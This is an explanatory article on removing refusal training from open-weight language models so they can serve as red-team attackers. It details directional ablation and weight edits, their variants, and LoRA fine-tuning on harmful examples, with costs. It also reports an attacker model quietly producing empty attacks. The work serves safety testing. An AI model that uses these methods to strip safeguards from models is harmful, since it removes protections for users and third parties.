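# Removing refusals from a language model so that it can serve as a red-teamer

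## Why would a safety tester want a model that does not refuse?

A large language model is a program trained to continue text. Chatbots built on such models will attempt almost anything a user types, so before release, developers train the models to decline harmful requests, such as a request for working malware or for a harassment campaign against a named person. This is called refusal training, and a refusal is a response in which the model declines a request.

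People keep finding jailbreaks, which are ways to word a harmful request so that a model trained to refuse it complies. Developers and outside researchers therefore attack models, with permission, to find these failures before others do. This is called red-teaming, after military exercises in which one side plays the enemy. Human testers once did nearly all of this work, but language models now do much of it, with one model writing attacks on another.

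A safety-trained model often refuses to write attacks because these requests closely resemble the ones it learned to decline. Researchers who want a strong attacker therefore sometimes take a model whose parameters anyone can download and remove its refusals first.

### The attacker, the target and the judge

The main reason to automate red-teaming is scale. Companies relied on people to probe their models by hand, as Mazeika, Phan and colleagues noted in *HarmBench* (2024), and people cannot cover the full range of situations a model will meet. *HarmBench* introduced a shared test of 510 harmful behaviours and used it to compare 18 ways of attacking 33 models and defences.

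When a language model does the attacking, it sends messages to a target, which is the model under test, and a judge, which is a model or a simpler classifier, scores the target's replies. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical recent loop. The tester gives the attacker a goal, meaning a request that the target ought to refuse. The attacker writes a message, the target replies, and the judge scores the reply 0 for no violation of the safety rules, 1 for a violation or 2 for a severe one. The attacker receives the score, revises its plan and writes the next message. It has eight turns to reach a 2, and if it runs out, it can go back to a promising point in the conversation and try again. The attacker therefore has to read replies closely, adjust to them, and keep going when the target declines.

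Testers sum up many such runs in the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests for which the attacker gets the target to comply. Suppose a tester has 50 requests and allows 25 tries at each, and the target complies at least once on 20 of the 50. The attack success rate is 20/50, or 40%. Mazeika and colleagues wrote their version of the count as

ASR = (1/N) Σ c(f(xᵢ), y)

where y is the harmful behaviour, x₁ to x_N are the attacker's prompts, f(xᵢ) is the target's answer to one of them, and c is a judge that returns 1 if the answer exhibits the behaviour and 0 if it does not. This version averages over prompts and not over requests. If 60 of the 1,250 tries in the example worked, it gives 4.8% for the very same experiment. Two published attack success rates are hard to compare until one knows how many tries each attacker had. Smaller choices move the number too: Mazeika and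 colleagues found that the length of answer they let the target write could shift it by up to 30% under the scoring methods common at the time.

Judges also make mistakes. Rahman and colleagues compared theirs with the verdicts of two doctoral students in cybersecurity on 279 conversations. It flagged about 10% of the harmless conversations and missed about 15% of the violations. Calling the first error rate α and the second β,

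observed rate = (1 − β) × true rate + α × (1 − true rate)

They observed an average attack success rate of 70.6%, rounded the two error rates to 12% and 15% to be cautious, and printed a corrected figure of about 70%. Their formula in fact gives 80%. (The correction is rough in any case, since the error rates cover violations of any severity and only a severe one counts as a success.)

When a judge's feedback guides an attacker, the attacker adapts to that judge. According to *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), an attacker trained on feedback from a typical content-safety model may end up writing only attacks that elicit profanity, even though the safety model can detect other kinds of harm. One precaution is to leave the final scoring to a second judge that took no part in the attack, as Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues did in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends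 for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025).

### How a model learns to refuse

After its initial training on trillions of words of text, a language model has little tendency to refuse requests. Developers usually add that tendency in two steps.

They begin with example answers. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with the answer it wants, and trains the model to imitate those answers. Most of the pairs are ordinary questions and good replies. A minority pair a harmful prompt with a refusal. Training then minimises

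L = −E [ Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁) ]

where x is a prompt, y is the wanted answer, E is the average over all the pairs, and π is the probability that the model assigns to each next piece of the answer, given the prompt and the pieces before it. The loss falls as the wanted answers become more likely. Notice that the formula has no separate term for safety. A refusal is one more answer to imitate.

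Making about 5% of the training examples refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of harmful prompts, according to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which takes the figures from earlier work by Bianchi and colleagues. The proportion is similar in the Olmo 3 models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI published. In the example-answer stage of the smaller reasoning model, about 90,000 of 2.27 million examples, or 4%, concerned safety, by the counts in *Olmo 3* (2025). About 70% were mathematics, science and code.

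In the next stage, preference training, the developer gives the model two answers to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected, and trains it to make the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. For a harmful prompt, the chosen answer is a refusal. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Index SLM Technical Report*, used the model's own reply as the rejected answer and tried two sources for the refusal. Training on refusals written by people raised the refusal rate and made the model lose other things it had learned, because the model assigned their wording such a low probability. Refusals that the model wrote when instructed to refuse had neither side effect.

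Preference training sometimes adds little to a model's safety. In the multilingual safety training that *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) covers, most harmful prompts yielded no preference pair, because the model never complied with them after the first step and so gave no harmful response to use as the rejected example. Preference training raised the safety score of the larger Olmo 3 reasoning model only from 64.8 to 65.3. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, then raised it to 68.8, and a longer run of that stage raised it to 83.6.

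Refusal training also hinders people with good reasons to ask. *How I Aligned Your Model* reports that the same training that lowers attack success makes models refuse more harmless prompts. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) documents this problem among people who defend computer networks, using data from a sanctioned student cyber defence competition. Red-teamers are in much the same position, because the training teaches a model to react to the text of a request, and neither example answers nor preference pairs give it a way to check who is asking.

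### What open weights allow

A tester who uses a model through its provider sends text and gets text back. The provider keeps the weights, the billions of numbers set in training, and decides which version of the model each customer can use. For instance, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that want Mythos for beneficial work in those fields have to apply, and Anthropic chooses whom to admit.

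Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and run it without applying for access. Users can train the model further, edit its weights directly, and observe its computation as it runs, which they cannot do through a provider's text interface.

What there is to watch takes a little explaining. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers. Index-1.9B, the small open-weight model that Li and colleagues built at the Chinese video company Bilibili, has lists of 2,048 numbers and 36 layers. Each layer reads the current list, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

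new list = old list + what the layer computed

This running list is the residual stream. The model's activations are the numbers in this list and inside the layers as the model processes a particular text. Unlike the weights, they change with the prompt. After the last layer, the model converts the final list into a probability for every possible next token (65,029 in Index-1.9B), picks a token, adds it to the text, and starts again.

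A list of 2,048 numbers is also a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. If the requests a model refuses lie further along some direction in that space than the requests it answers, anyone who has the weights can look for that direction and interfere with it.

### When the attacker refuses

Rahman and colleagues, who work at George Mason University and Amazon, needed a model to generate attacks for 100 harmful goals from a standard test set. Most of the instruction-following models they tried refused, even when the instructions explicitly called the task red-teaming. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, produced a usable attack for 16, 21 and 17 of the 100 goals against three targets.

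These completion rates count the goals for which Llama wrote something usable, whether or not it then worked. Llama's attack success rate cannot be higher than its completion rate, because an attack has to be written before it can succeed. Against the same three targets, attackers that did comply had average success rates of 84%, 86% and 65%. The largest of those attackers was less than half Llama's size, and the smallest had 0.6 billion parameters. The attacks Llama did complete were also mostly weak.

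Llama failed in two ways. The software that runs the loop requires the attacker's output in a fixed format, with separate fields for the tactics, the plan, the reasoning and the next message to the target. Sometimes Llama ignored the format and wrote a paragraph refusing to help. The software could not parse it, so the run stopped, on the first turn or a later one. At other times Llama filled in every field correctly, but its message contained no real attack. The target kept replying and the judge kept scoring through a long conversation with no jailbreak attempts.

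A well-formed but empty attack is arguably worse for a tester than a crash, because a crash is visible. From the score alone, a run with an empty attack looks the same as one in which the target withstood a real attack, so a tester who did not read the transcripts would conclude that the target was robust when the run had not tested it.

Both failures have partial remedies. Software can reduce plain refusals by forcing the attacker's output into the required format, but the model may then fill the fields with nothing useful. To reduce empty attacks, Rahman and colleagues tried extensive prompt engineering, or rewording the attacker's instructions. Empty attacks became rarer but were still too common for such models to be viable across the full test set.

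These results don't cleanly measure how much refusals reduce an attacker's success, because Llama differs from the compliant attackers in many other ways. Rahman and colleagues left for future work an experiment that would vary the attacker and track both its compliance and its success. These gaps hardly matter to a working tester, though, because a model with a ceiling of 21% is too reluctant to be useful as an attacker, however able it is.

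### Attackers chosen because they comply

Rahman and colleagues ended up using three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-3, the only models that consistently performed the task. Researchers have long chosen attacker models for their compliance. Panfilov and colleagues explain that earlier studies typically used only models with minimal safety training, such as Vicuna-13b and Mixtral-8x7b, because safety-trained models would refuse to take part. Academic researchers made Vicuna, a chatbot, from Meta's first Llama models in 2023, and the French company Mistral released Mixtral at the end of that year.

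But both are now very weak compared with the models that need testing. Panfilov and colleagues tested more than 600 attacker-target pairs and found that attack success drops sharply once the target is more capable than the attacker. A tester who uses an old, compliant attacker may therefore mistake the attacker's limits for the target's safety.

The Qwen-3 attackers still drew a severe violation on 61% of the 100 goals from OpenAI's much more capable GPT-5.5, whose only added protection was a safety prompt. Ability also mattered among the compliant attackers, though. The 8-billion-parameter version averaged 76% across targets, and the 0.6-billion-parameter version averaged 65%. Rahman and colleagues write that reproducible red-teaming currently rests on "the incidental availability of a compliant model", and nothing obliges Alibaba to keep its next Qwen model as compliant.

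### Helpful-only models and their substitutes

Large laboratories have the easier option of keeping a helpful-only model, a version trained to follow instructions without refusal training, usually for internal testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 mentions a helpful-only version with no safeguards, and explains that outside evaluators may test the model with harmlessness training, without it, or both.

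OpenAI has used a model that does not refuse as an attacker. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) had an internal helpful-only model try to make a target break its developer's instructions, and compared two methods using the same number of tries. In one, every try was independent. In the other, the attacker saw the result of each try before writing the next. The second method succeeded more often, and its lead grew with the number of tries. The comparison would have been impossible if the attacker had refused to take part.

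Laboratories guard helpful-only models closely, so most outside researchers have to start from an open-weight model that has already been through refusal training. If they change its weights so that it stops refusing, it becomes a refusal-removed model, also commonly called "uncensored", "unlocked" or "abliterated". Unlike a helpful-only model, which never had refusal training, a refusal-removed model has had that training undone, and this may damage something else in the model. Rahman and colleagues considered removing refusals to get more attacker models, but decided against it, partly for lack of time and partly because they thought such sensitive work belongs in controlled settings with restricted access.

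Researchers can reduce a model's refusals in three ways. Directional ablation uses the refusal direction, which is the direction in the residual stream that separates requests the model refuses from those it answers. It removes the component of the model's activations, or of its weights' output, that lies along this direction. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a small, chosen set of examples so that it learns to comply instead of refusing. Persona prompting leaves the weights alone and gives the model a role or context in which it refuses less.

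## How does removing one direction inside a model stop it refusing?

Directional ablation came from research into how models work, not from red-teaming. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models and found that each model's refusals depended on a single direction in its residual stream. The models mostly stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was removed, and they refused harmless ones when it was added.

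The method involves no further training. Young (2026) reports in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that a few hundred example prompts and one graphics processor are enough, and the mathematics is simple enough to do by hand.

### Finding the direction

The researcher runs the model on two sets of prompts, harmful requests and harmless ones, and records the residual stream at the end of each prompt, just before the model starts its reply. A chat model that answers straight away has to commit itself at about that point, since its first words will usually be either an apology or the start of an answer. The researcher then averages the recorded activations over each set and subtracts one average from the other:

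full difference = harmful mean − harmless mean

The direction is a difference in means, which is the model's average activation on harmful prompts minus its average activation on harmless ones. Single prompts vary in subject, length and wording, and much of that variation cancels in the averages. The difference keeps whatever the harmful prompts have in common and the harmless ones lack.

Suppose the residual stream held two numbers instead of thousands, and its mean was (4, 5) on harmful prompts and (1, 1) on harmless ones. The difference between the means is (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the difference by its length gives a direction of length one, r = (0.6, 0.8).

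The component r·h measures how far an activation h lies along r. It is found by multiplying the matching numbers in r and h and adding the results. The harmful mean has component 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 5 = 6.4, and the harmless mean has 1.4. The gap of 5.0 equals the length of the difference vector between the two means.

Every layer has its own pair of means, so a real model yields many candidate directions. Arditi and colleagues compared candidates on a separate set of prompts, chose one that worked well, and used it as r throughout the model. The "single direction" in their title therefore means one direction for the whole model, not one per layer.

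Researchers still compute the direction this way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) does so for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, though separately at each layer, and uses the result to measure how closely the activations on a given question align with refusal. To validate this measure, the paper tests whether adding and removing the direction changes the models' behaviour as expected.

### Taking the direction out

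Ablation subtracts from each activation its component along r:

h′ = h − (r·h) r

If r is (0.6, 0.8), the activation (2, 6) has a component along r of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.0. Subtracting 6.0 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) leaves (−1.6, 1.2), whose component along r is 0.6 × (−1.6) + 0.8 × 1.2 = 0. The part of the activation at right angles to r doesn't change, so in a model with 2,048 numbers in its residual stream, the other 2,047 dimensions stay the same.

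Removing the component along r makes the harmful and harmless means identical, because they differed only along r. The harmful mean (4, 5) becomes (4, 5) − 6.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12), and the harmless mean (1, 1) becomes (1, 1) − 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.16, −0.12). Single prompts still differ in many other ways, and a model may well hold other traces of the fact that a request is harmful. But if later layers start a refusal when the component along r is high, they should no longer do so, because that component is now zero for every prompt.

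The researcher has to subtract the direction from the residual stream at every layer and for every token. If they removed it at only one layer, a later layer could add it back.

### The same edit in the weights

Ablating activations means intervening in the model's computation each time it runs. The researcher can get the same effect by changing the weights once. What a layer adds to the stream is the product of a weight matrix W and some input x. Removing the part along r from that product gives

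Wx − r(rᵀWx) = (W − r(rᵀW)) x

so the researcher can replace W with

W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

and never touch the activations. (rᵀ is r written as a row, and rᵀW lists how much each column of W contributes along r.)

For example, let W have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1). The input (2, 0) then produces the output (2, 6), the same activation as before. Here rᵀW = (3, 2), and r(rᵀW) has the rows (1.8, 1.2) and (2.4, 1.6). Subtracting this from W gives W′, with rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). The same input now produces (−1.6, 1.2), which matches the result of ablating the activation.

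The residual stream is the sum of the token's starting list and everything the layers add, so if none of these has a component along r, the sum has none either. Arditi and colleagues used this fact to prove that editing every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that supplies the starting list, is equivalent to ablating the activations at every step. The edit produces an ordinary set of weights that anyone can run like the original. People first used the term "abliteration", a blend of "ablation" and "obliteration", for this weight edit. Petrov (2026), in *On the Failure of Topic-Matched Contrast Baselines in Multi-Directional Refusal Abliteration*, traces the term to a developer known as FailSpy.

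The proof assumes that a matrix's output goes straight into the stream, but in some recent models it doesn't. According to Young, Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1 first normalise the output and multiply each number in it by its own factor. Dividing the whole output by one number is harmless, because a zero component along r stays zero. Multiplying its numbers by different factors can bring back some of the removed direction, which leaves the edit incomplete. If the factors were 1 and 2, for example, the cleaned output (−1.6, 1.2) would enter the stream as (−1.6, 2.4), whose component along r is 0.96. Four of the eight larger models Young studied rescale their outputs this way, so a refusal that survives abliteration in one of them may be due more to the architecture than to the safety training.

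### The test on 13 models

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 open-weight chat models that were popular at the time, with up to 72 billion parameters. They gave each model 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set, both with and without ablation. Llama-3 8B refused 95% of the requests before ablation and 1% after. In all 13 models, removing one direction eliminated most refusals.

Adding the direction has the opposite effect from removing it. When Arditi and colleagues added the full difference to the activations for 100 harmless requests, the models began to refuse them. In the two-number example, adding (3, 4) to the harmless mean (1, 1) gives the harmful mean, (4, 5), so a harmless prompt now resembles a harmful one along r. Almost any damage to a model might make it refuse less, but general damage would hardly make it refuse harmless requests, so r must carry something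 that the models use in determining whether to refuse.

The fall in refusals from 95% to 1% does not show how useful the model would be to a tester, because a reply can avoid refusing and still be useless. The requests were also single, direct questions, which is a very different task from planning an attack over many turns. The original work found that the models kept nearly all of their general ability, but later work has qualified that claim.

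### Why zero can be the wrong target

Ablation sets the component along r to zero for every prompt. In the example, harmless prompts have a mean component of 1.4, so ablation lowers a harmful prompt's component below the harmless mean. It also shifts the harmless prompts, which didn't need changing.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, built a correction on this point. A linear function of an activation has no constant term, so an activation of all zeros always scores zero. An affine function may have a constant, which means that "no refusal" can sit anywhere along the direction. Typical activations are often far from zero, they argued, and nobody had given a reason to treat zero as neutral. Their edit removes the component and puts back the one that the harmless mean has:

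h′ = h − (r·h) r + (r·m) r

where m is the harmless mean. In the example r·m = 1.4, so the edit adds 1.4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.84, 1.12). The activation (2, 6) ends at (−0.76, 2.32) instead of (−1.6, 1.2). The harmless mean (1, 1) stays where it is, and the harmful mean (4, 5) lands exactly on it.

They also added an adjustable setting, α. After the correction, every prompt moves along r by α times the full difference between the harmless and harmful averages. At α = 0 a prompt has the component of an average harmless prompt, and at α = 1 that of an average harmful one, wherever it began. Simply adding the difference, as in the reverse test, gives a result that depends on where the prompt started, so a harmful prompt at 6.4 would end up at 11.4.

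Plain ablation may have worked on 13 models because it overshot the harmless mean only slightly. In the example, a component of zero corresponds to α = −0.28, because 1.4 − 0.28 × 5 = 0. Marshall and colleagues found that values of α a little below 0 and a little above 1 controlled refusal best in practice, so a mild overshoot may even help. Overshooting becomes a problem when zero is far from both means. If a model's harmless prompts averaged 50 along r and its harmful ones averaged 55, ablation would move activations at least ten times as far as the gap between the means, well outside the range the later layers normally receive.

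Something like this seems to have happened in one model that Marshall and colleagues tested, a chat version of RWKV v5, which is a recurrent network rather than a transformer like most chatbots. Plain ablation turned its replies into strings of digits and fragments, while the affine edit gave fluent text. The model's activations showed that ablation was a far stronger intervention there than in Llama 2. The affine edit controlled refusal in ten models, including Llama 3 70B, though not perfectly in all of them. Gibberish is reported for only one model, so the affine account is better read as an explanation of when plain ablation goes wrong than as evidence that it usually does.

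### Which harmless prompts to subtract

The harmless mean also matters earlier, when the researcher computes r. If the harmful prompts are about hacking and fraud and the harmless ones are about cooking and travel, the difference between the means reflects subject as well as refusal. An obvious remedy is to match the subjects, for example by comparing requests to break into a network with questions about running one. Anyone trained in experimental design would probably expect the resulting direction to reflect refusal more and subject less.

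Petrov tried this and it failed badly. Petrov sorted 481 harmful prompts into nine categories, wrote harmless prompts on the same subject for each, and extracted directions from a small model, Qwen 3.5 2B. The test was ten harmful requests, all of which the unedited model refused. With directions from a general pool of harmless prompts, editing any one of six layers brought refusals to zero. With the matched prompts, no edit at any layer or strength prevented more than one refusal in ten. (The general pool was less general than it sounds. It included cybersecurity tutorials and military history, and the method worked anyway.)

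Petrov argues that subtracting prompts on the same subject cancels the subject and leaves a difference about a tenth as long, too short for its removal to disturb the model. This is hard to reconcile with the formula for ablation, which first scales r to length one, so that differences of (0.3, 0.4) and (3, 4) produce the same edit. The length could matter if Petrov's edit used the raw differences. A vector a tenth as long would then make the edit only a hundredth as strong, because the vector enters the formula twice. A short difference might instead be a noisier estimate of the direction. Petrov's comparison is some evidence that noise isn't the full explanation, since one version of the matched directions captured 60% of a reference refusal signal, against 69% for the unmatched ones, and still had no effect.

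Other researchers have also found working directions with prompts that are closer in subject. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* compares refused and answered prompts from one collection of safety prompts. In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) likewise compared harmful and borderline requests that a model consistently refused with others it consistently answered. Neither matched subjects as strictly as Petrov did, but both avoided much of the difference in subject that comes from comparing, say, hacking with cooking, and removing the direction still worked. Petrov's result comes from ten test requests on one two-billion-parameter model with an unusual architecture. It is a good reason to check any direction's effect before relying on it, but it does not establish that matching subjects ruins the method in general.

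### Later kinds of abliteration

Most methods since 2024 change one part of the original procedure. Young's survey of them includes a lot of work available only as blog posts and code, so there is little evidence for some of these ideas.

Some methods correct the refusal direction itself. One, projected abliteration, removes the part of it that lies along the harmless mean. In the example, the part of (3, 4) that lies along (1, 1) is (3.5, 3.5), and removing it leaves (−0.5, 0.5). The harmless mean has no component along this new direction, so ablation no longer moves it. This solves the overshoot while keeping zero as the target, whereas Marshall and colleagues keep the original direction and change the target. Little of (3, 4) remains in this example because the two directions are almost parallel, which they need not be in a space of thousands of dimensions. Another method removes from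 r whatever overlaps with directions linked to particular skills or to writing style.

Others keep the weights at their original size. Each row of a weight matrix produces one number of the output, and a shorter row tends to produce a smaller number. In the earlier example, the edit shortened the rows of W from about 2.2 and 3.2 to 1.1 and 0.8. Later layers were trained on inputs of a certain scale, so shrinking the rows may harm the model in ways unrelated to refusal. Magnitude-preserving abliteration therefore restores the original row lengths. However, stretching rows by different amounts lets a little of r back into the output, much as the separate factors in Gemma and OLMo do.

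A third approach removes several directions. Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, started from the suspicion that harmful prompts do not form one neat cloud with a meaningful centre. They used a self-organising map, a set of points that training spreads out over the data so that each settles in a different region. At every step the training picks one harmful activation x and moves the nearest point w, and to a lesser extent that point's neighbours, a fraction α of the way towards it:

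new w = w + α (x − w)

The method subtracts the mean for harmless prompts from each point to get candidate directions, then searches for the combination whose removal makes the model comply most often.

The original method is a special case of this. Piras and colleagues proved that a map with only one point settles near the mean of the harmful activations, with an error of at most

(1 − α)ᵗ × (starting distance) + α × (variance of the data)

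after t steps. The first term dies away: with α = 0.1, only about half a percent of the starting distance is left after 50 steps. The second is small when α is small. One point therefore gives back, nearly enough, the difference in means.

Removing several directions worked better than removing one, and better than purpose-built jailbreak attacks, on seven ordinary chat models and one with an added defence. Part of the advantage may come from the search, since the single-direction method had no comparable tuning. The result also doesn't show that refusal itself has several dimensions, and researchers disagree about whether it does.

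Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA) uses an optimiser to find a change in the model's weights, rather than removing a chosen direction. The optimiser fits each edited matrix separately, aiming to keep its outputs for harmless prompts unchanged and to move its outputs for harmful prompts towards those that harmless prompts produce. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, ARA relies on these internal outputs and does not use the text of the model's answers.

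The name refers to the rank of a matrix, roughly the number of independent directions in it. In the earlier example, the columns of the subtracted matrix, (1.8, 2.4) and (1.2, 1.6), are 3r and 2r. Both are multiples of r, so the edit has rank one, as does any edit that removes a single direction. ARA's edits can have a much higher rank, so they can alter a refusal mechanism that no single direction describes, provided it shows up in the outputs of the matrices being edited. Young warns that this extra freedom also lets the optimiser fit peculiarities of the prompts it was given. ARA's developer released it as software with no published evaluation, and Young's comparison across five pairs of older and newer models is the first independent evaluation.

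### Models that reason before they answer

The chat models of 2024 mostly began their reply immediately, so the end of the prompt was a natural place to look for a decision to refuse. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which is often long, and the decision could occur anywhere in it.

Yamaguchi and colleagues tested whether a reasoning model's decision to refuse is fixed before its chain of thought begins. For each prompt, they had a model write five chains of thought, then five answers from each chain, and scored every answer from 0 for a refusal to 1 for full compliance. If the decision were already fixed, the choice of chain would not affect the scores, but it affected them a lot. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the scores for one prompt had an average standard deviation of 0.212, which fell to 0.108 among answers that shared a chain. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model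 from OpenAI, it fell from 0.045 to 0.003, so the outcome was almost certain once the chain was written.

They therefore computed two versions of the refusal direction for each model, one from activations at the end of the prompt and one from activations averaged over the chain of thought. The two generally pointed in quite different directions. Removing either one cut refusals sharply on 487 prompts that had not gone into the averages, though a small subset of them had helped to choose which layer's direction to use:

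| Model | Refused before ablation | After removing the end-of-prompt direction | After removing the chain-of-thought direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% | 7.0% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0% | 8.5% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7% | 10.1% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8% | 4.1% | 3.9% |

These numbers slightly overstate how well the method works. Yamaguchi and colleagues averaged the scores over repeated attempts and counted a refusal when the average was below 0.4, so a model that refused half the time and complied fully the other half would not count as refusing. The prompts also included borderline requests, many of which the models answered anyway.

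A harder test used 24 prompts that all four models reliably refused. After ablation with the better of each model's two directions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B averaged 0.89, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B 0.82, Qwen3-8B 0.60 and GPT-OSS-20B 0.56. The choice of direction made a large difference for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which averaged 0.29 with the end-of-prompt direction, and much less difference for the others.

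GPT-OSS-20B's low average scores have two different causes. With the end-of-prompt direction removed, 40% of its attempts never finished because the reasoning looped or turned to gibberish, and unfinished attempts score zero. The overall average was 0.56, so the attempts that did finish must have averaged about 0.93, which is close to full compliance. With the chain-of-thought direction removed, only 4% of attempts failed to finish, but the average was 0.52, so the model was still refusing or hedging much of the time. Both problems make the model less useful as a red-teamer, and failing to finish two attempts in five is not obviously better than refusing them.

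Yamaguchi and colleagues also found that the edited models did worse on most of the hard reasoning tests, typically losing 5% to 30% of their original score. They conclude that one direction separates refusal from general ability less cleanly in reasoning models than in the earlier chat models. Some of this difference may come from the tests, because a small disturbance at every token can build up far more over a long chain of thought than in a short answer. The four models also differ in their safety training. GPT-OSS-20B was explicitly trained to reason about safety rules, but there is no record of the two DeepSeek models having safety training of their own.

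## How does fine-tuning remove refusals, and how does it differ from ablation?

Directional ablation removes a signal from the model and leaves the rest of the network as it was. Fine-tuning repeats the procedure that taught the model to refuse, but gives it different answers to imitate, so it doesn't require knowing where in the model refusals arise.

### Why a few examples can be enough

A researcher can undo refusal training by fine-tuning the model on harmful prompts paired with compliant answers, minimising the same loss as in the original training. The probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one, so making a compliant opening more likely makes "I'm sorry" less likely.

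The opening words matter most because the probability of each token depends on those before it:

P(answer | prompt) = P(y₁ | prompt) × P(y₂ | prompt, y₁) × …

A model is unlikely to refuse once its reply has begun as a helpful answer. Fine-tuning that changes the first few words therefore changes most of what follows, which is why some researchers say refusal training is only a few tokens deep.

Suppose a model can open its reply in two ways, with a refusal (98% likely) or with compliance (2%). It computes a score for each opening and turns the two scores into probabilities. If p is the current probability of compliance, one training step on a compliant example raises that opening's score by η(1 − p) and lowers the refusal's score by the same amount, where η sets the size of the step. With η = 1, three steps raise the probability of compliance from 2% to 13%, then 45%, then 71%. The first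 step changes the scores most because the model is then most likely to refuse, so a very confident refusal gives no protection in this example.

Real training adjusts the weights rather than the scores directly, but it can be nearly as quick. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) undid much of a small Llama 2 model's refusal training with ten examples and five weight updates.

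### How small the update can be

Adjusting every weight of a large model is expensive. For one with 65 billion parameters it takes more than 780 gigabytes of graphics memory, according to Volkov (2024), in *Badllama 3*. Researchers often use a cheaper method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which freezes each original weight matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A. An input x then gives

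h = Wx + BAx

and training changes only A and B. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins. If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it holds about 4.2 million numbers. The smallest possible update, with one column in B and one row in A, holds 4,096, or about a thousandth as many. In practice the matrices are usually somewhat wider.

Ablation's weight edit, W′ = W − r(rᵀW), fits the same formula, W + BA, with B = −r and A = rᵀW. In the two-number example, B is (−0.6, −0.8) written as a column and A is (3, 2), and adding their product to W gives the same W′. So both methods can make a low-rank change to the weights. Ablation computes one direction r from two averages and uses it throughout the model. LoRA instead learns a separate A and B for each matrix it adapts, and these can write to the residual stream in any direction that lowers the loss.

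### The early results

In October 2023, three teams reported that a small amount of fine-tuning could undo the refusal training of chat models. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10, 50 or 100 pairs of harmful requests and harmful answers. They then gave each model 330 other harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the replies for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples cost less than 20 cents and raised the share of replies scored 5 from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, the share rose from 0.3% to 50.0% with ten examples and to 80.3% with 50.

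OpenAI never published the weights of GPT-3.5 Turbo, so Qi and colleagues used its fine-tuning service, which trains a private copy of the model on examples that a customer uploads. Ablation can't be done through such a service because it requires access to the model's activations and weights. A provider can screen the uploaded examples, but Qi and colleagues also wrote ten examples with no harmful content that trained the model to take on an obedient identity. Fine-tuning on these raised the rate of harmful responses to 87.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and to as much as 72.1% for Llama 2. The test prompts invoked the same identity, so this result combines the effects of fine-tuning and the persona. The persona alone had drawn almost no harmful responses from the original models.

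Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, tested how widely the effect held. They trained eight models from five organisations on 100 examples each, using about one hour on one graphics processor. Before training, the models gave violating answers to between 0% and 25.5% of 200 harmful questions, and afterwards they all did so for at least 98%. The questions came from three categories of harm that were absent from the training examples, so the models had learned something more general than answers to particular topics.

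Two further tests in that study matter more for a red-teamer. The training examples were all single exchanges in English, yet the modified Llama 2 13B also complied with 98.5% of the questions in Chinese and 92.5% in French. In longer conversations, it still gave unsafe answers at the second turn in 28 of 30 cases, and slightly fewer by the fourth. These conversations were only four turns long and a person asked the questions, so they are only a modest test of what an attacker has to do.

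In *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) used LoRA to fine-tune Llama 2 70B, the largest model in this group, on one GPU for less than $200, including the cost of generating the training examples. The original model refused 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%), and the fine-tuned model refused 5 of them. Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by about one percentage point each, which is probably noise.

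By mid-2024 the cost had fallen much further. Volkov, at the research group Palisade, used LoRA to remove refusals from Meta's newer Llama 3 models. The 8-billion-parameter version took five minutes and under 50 cents of computing, and the 70-billion-parameter version took 45 minutes and under $2.50. The training sets were larger, at roughly 5,000 to 18,000 pairs, and the dollar figures don't include the work of making them. Most of the saving came from faster training software and from storing the frozen weights at lower precision. Both are general improvements to fine-tuning, and anything else that makes fine-tuning cheaper will also make removing refusals cheaper.

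### Why harmless data can erode refusals

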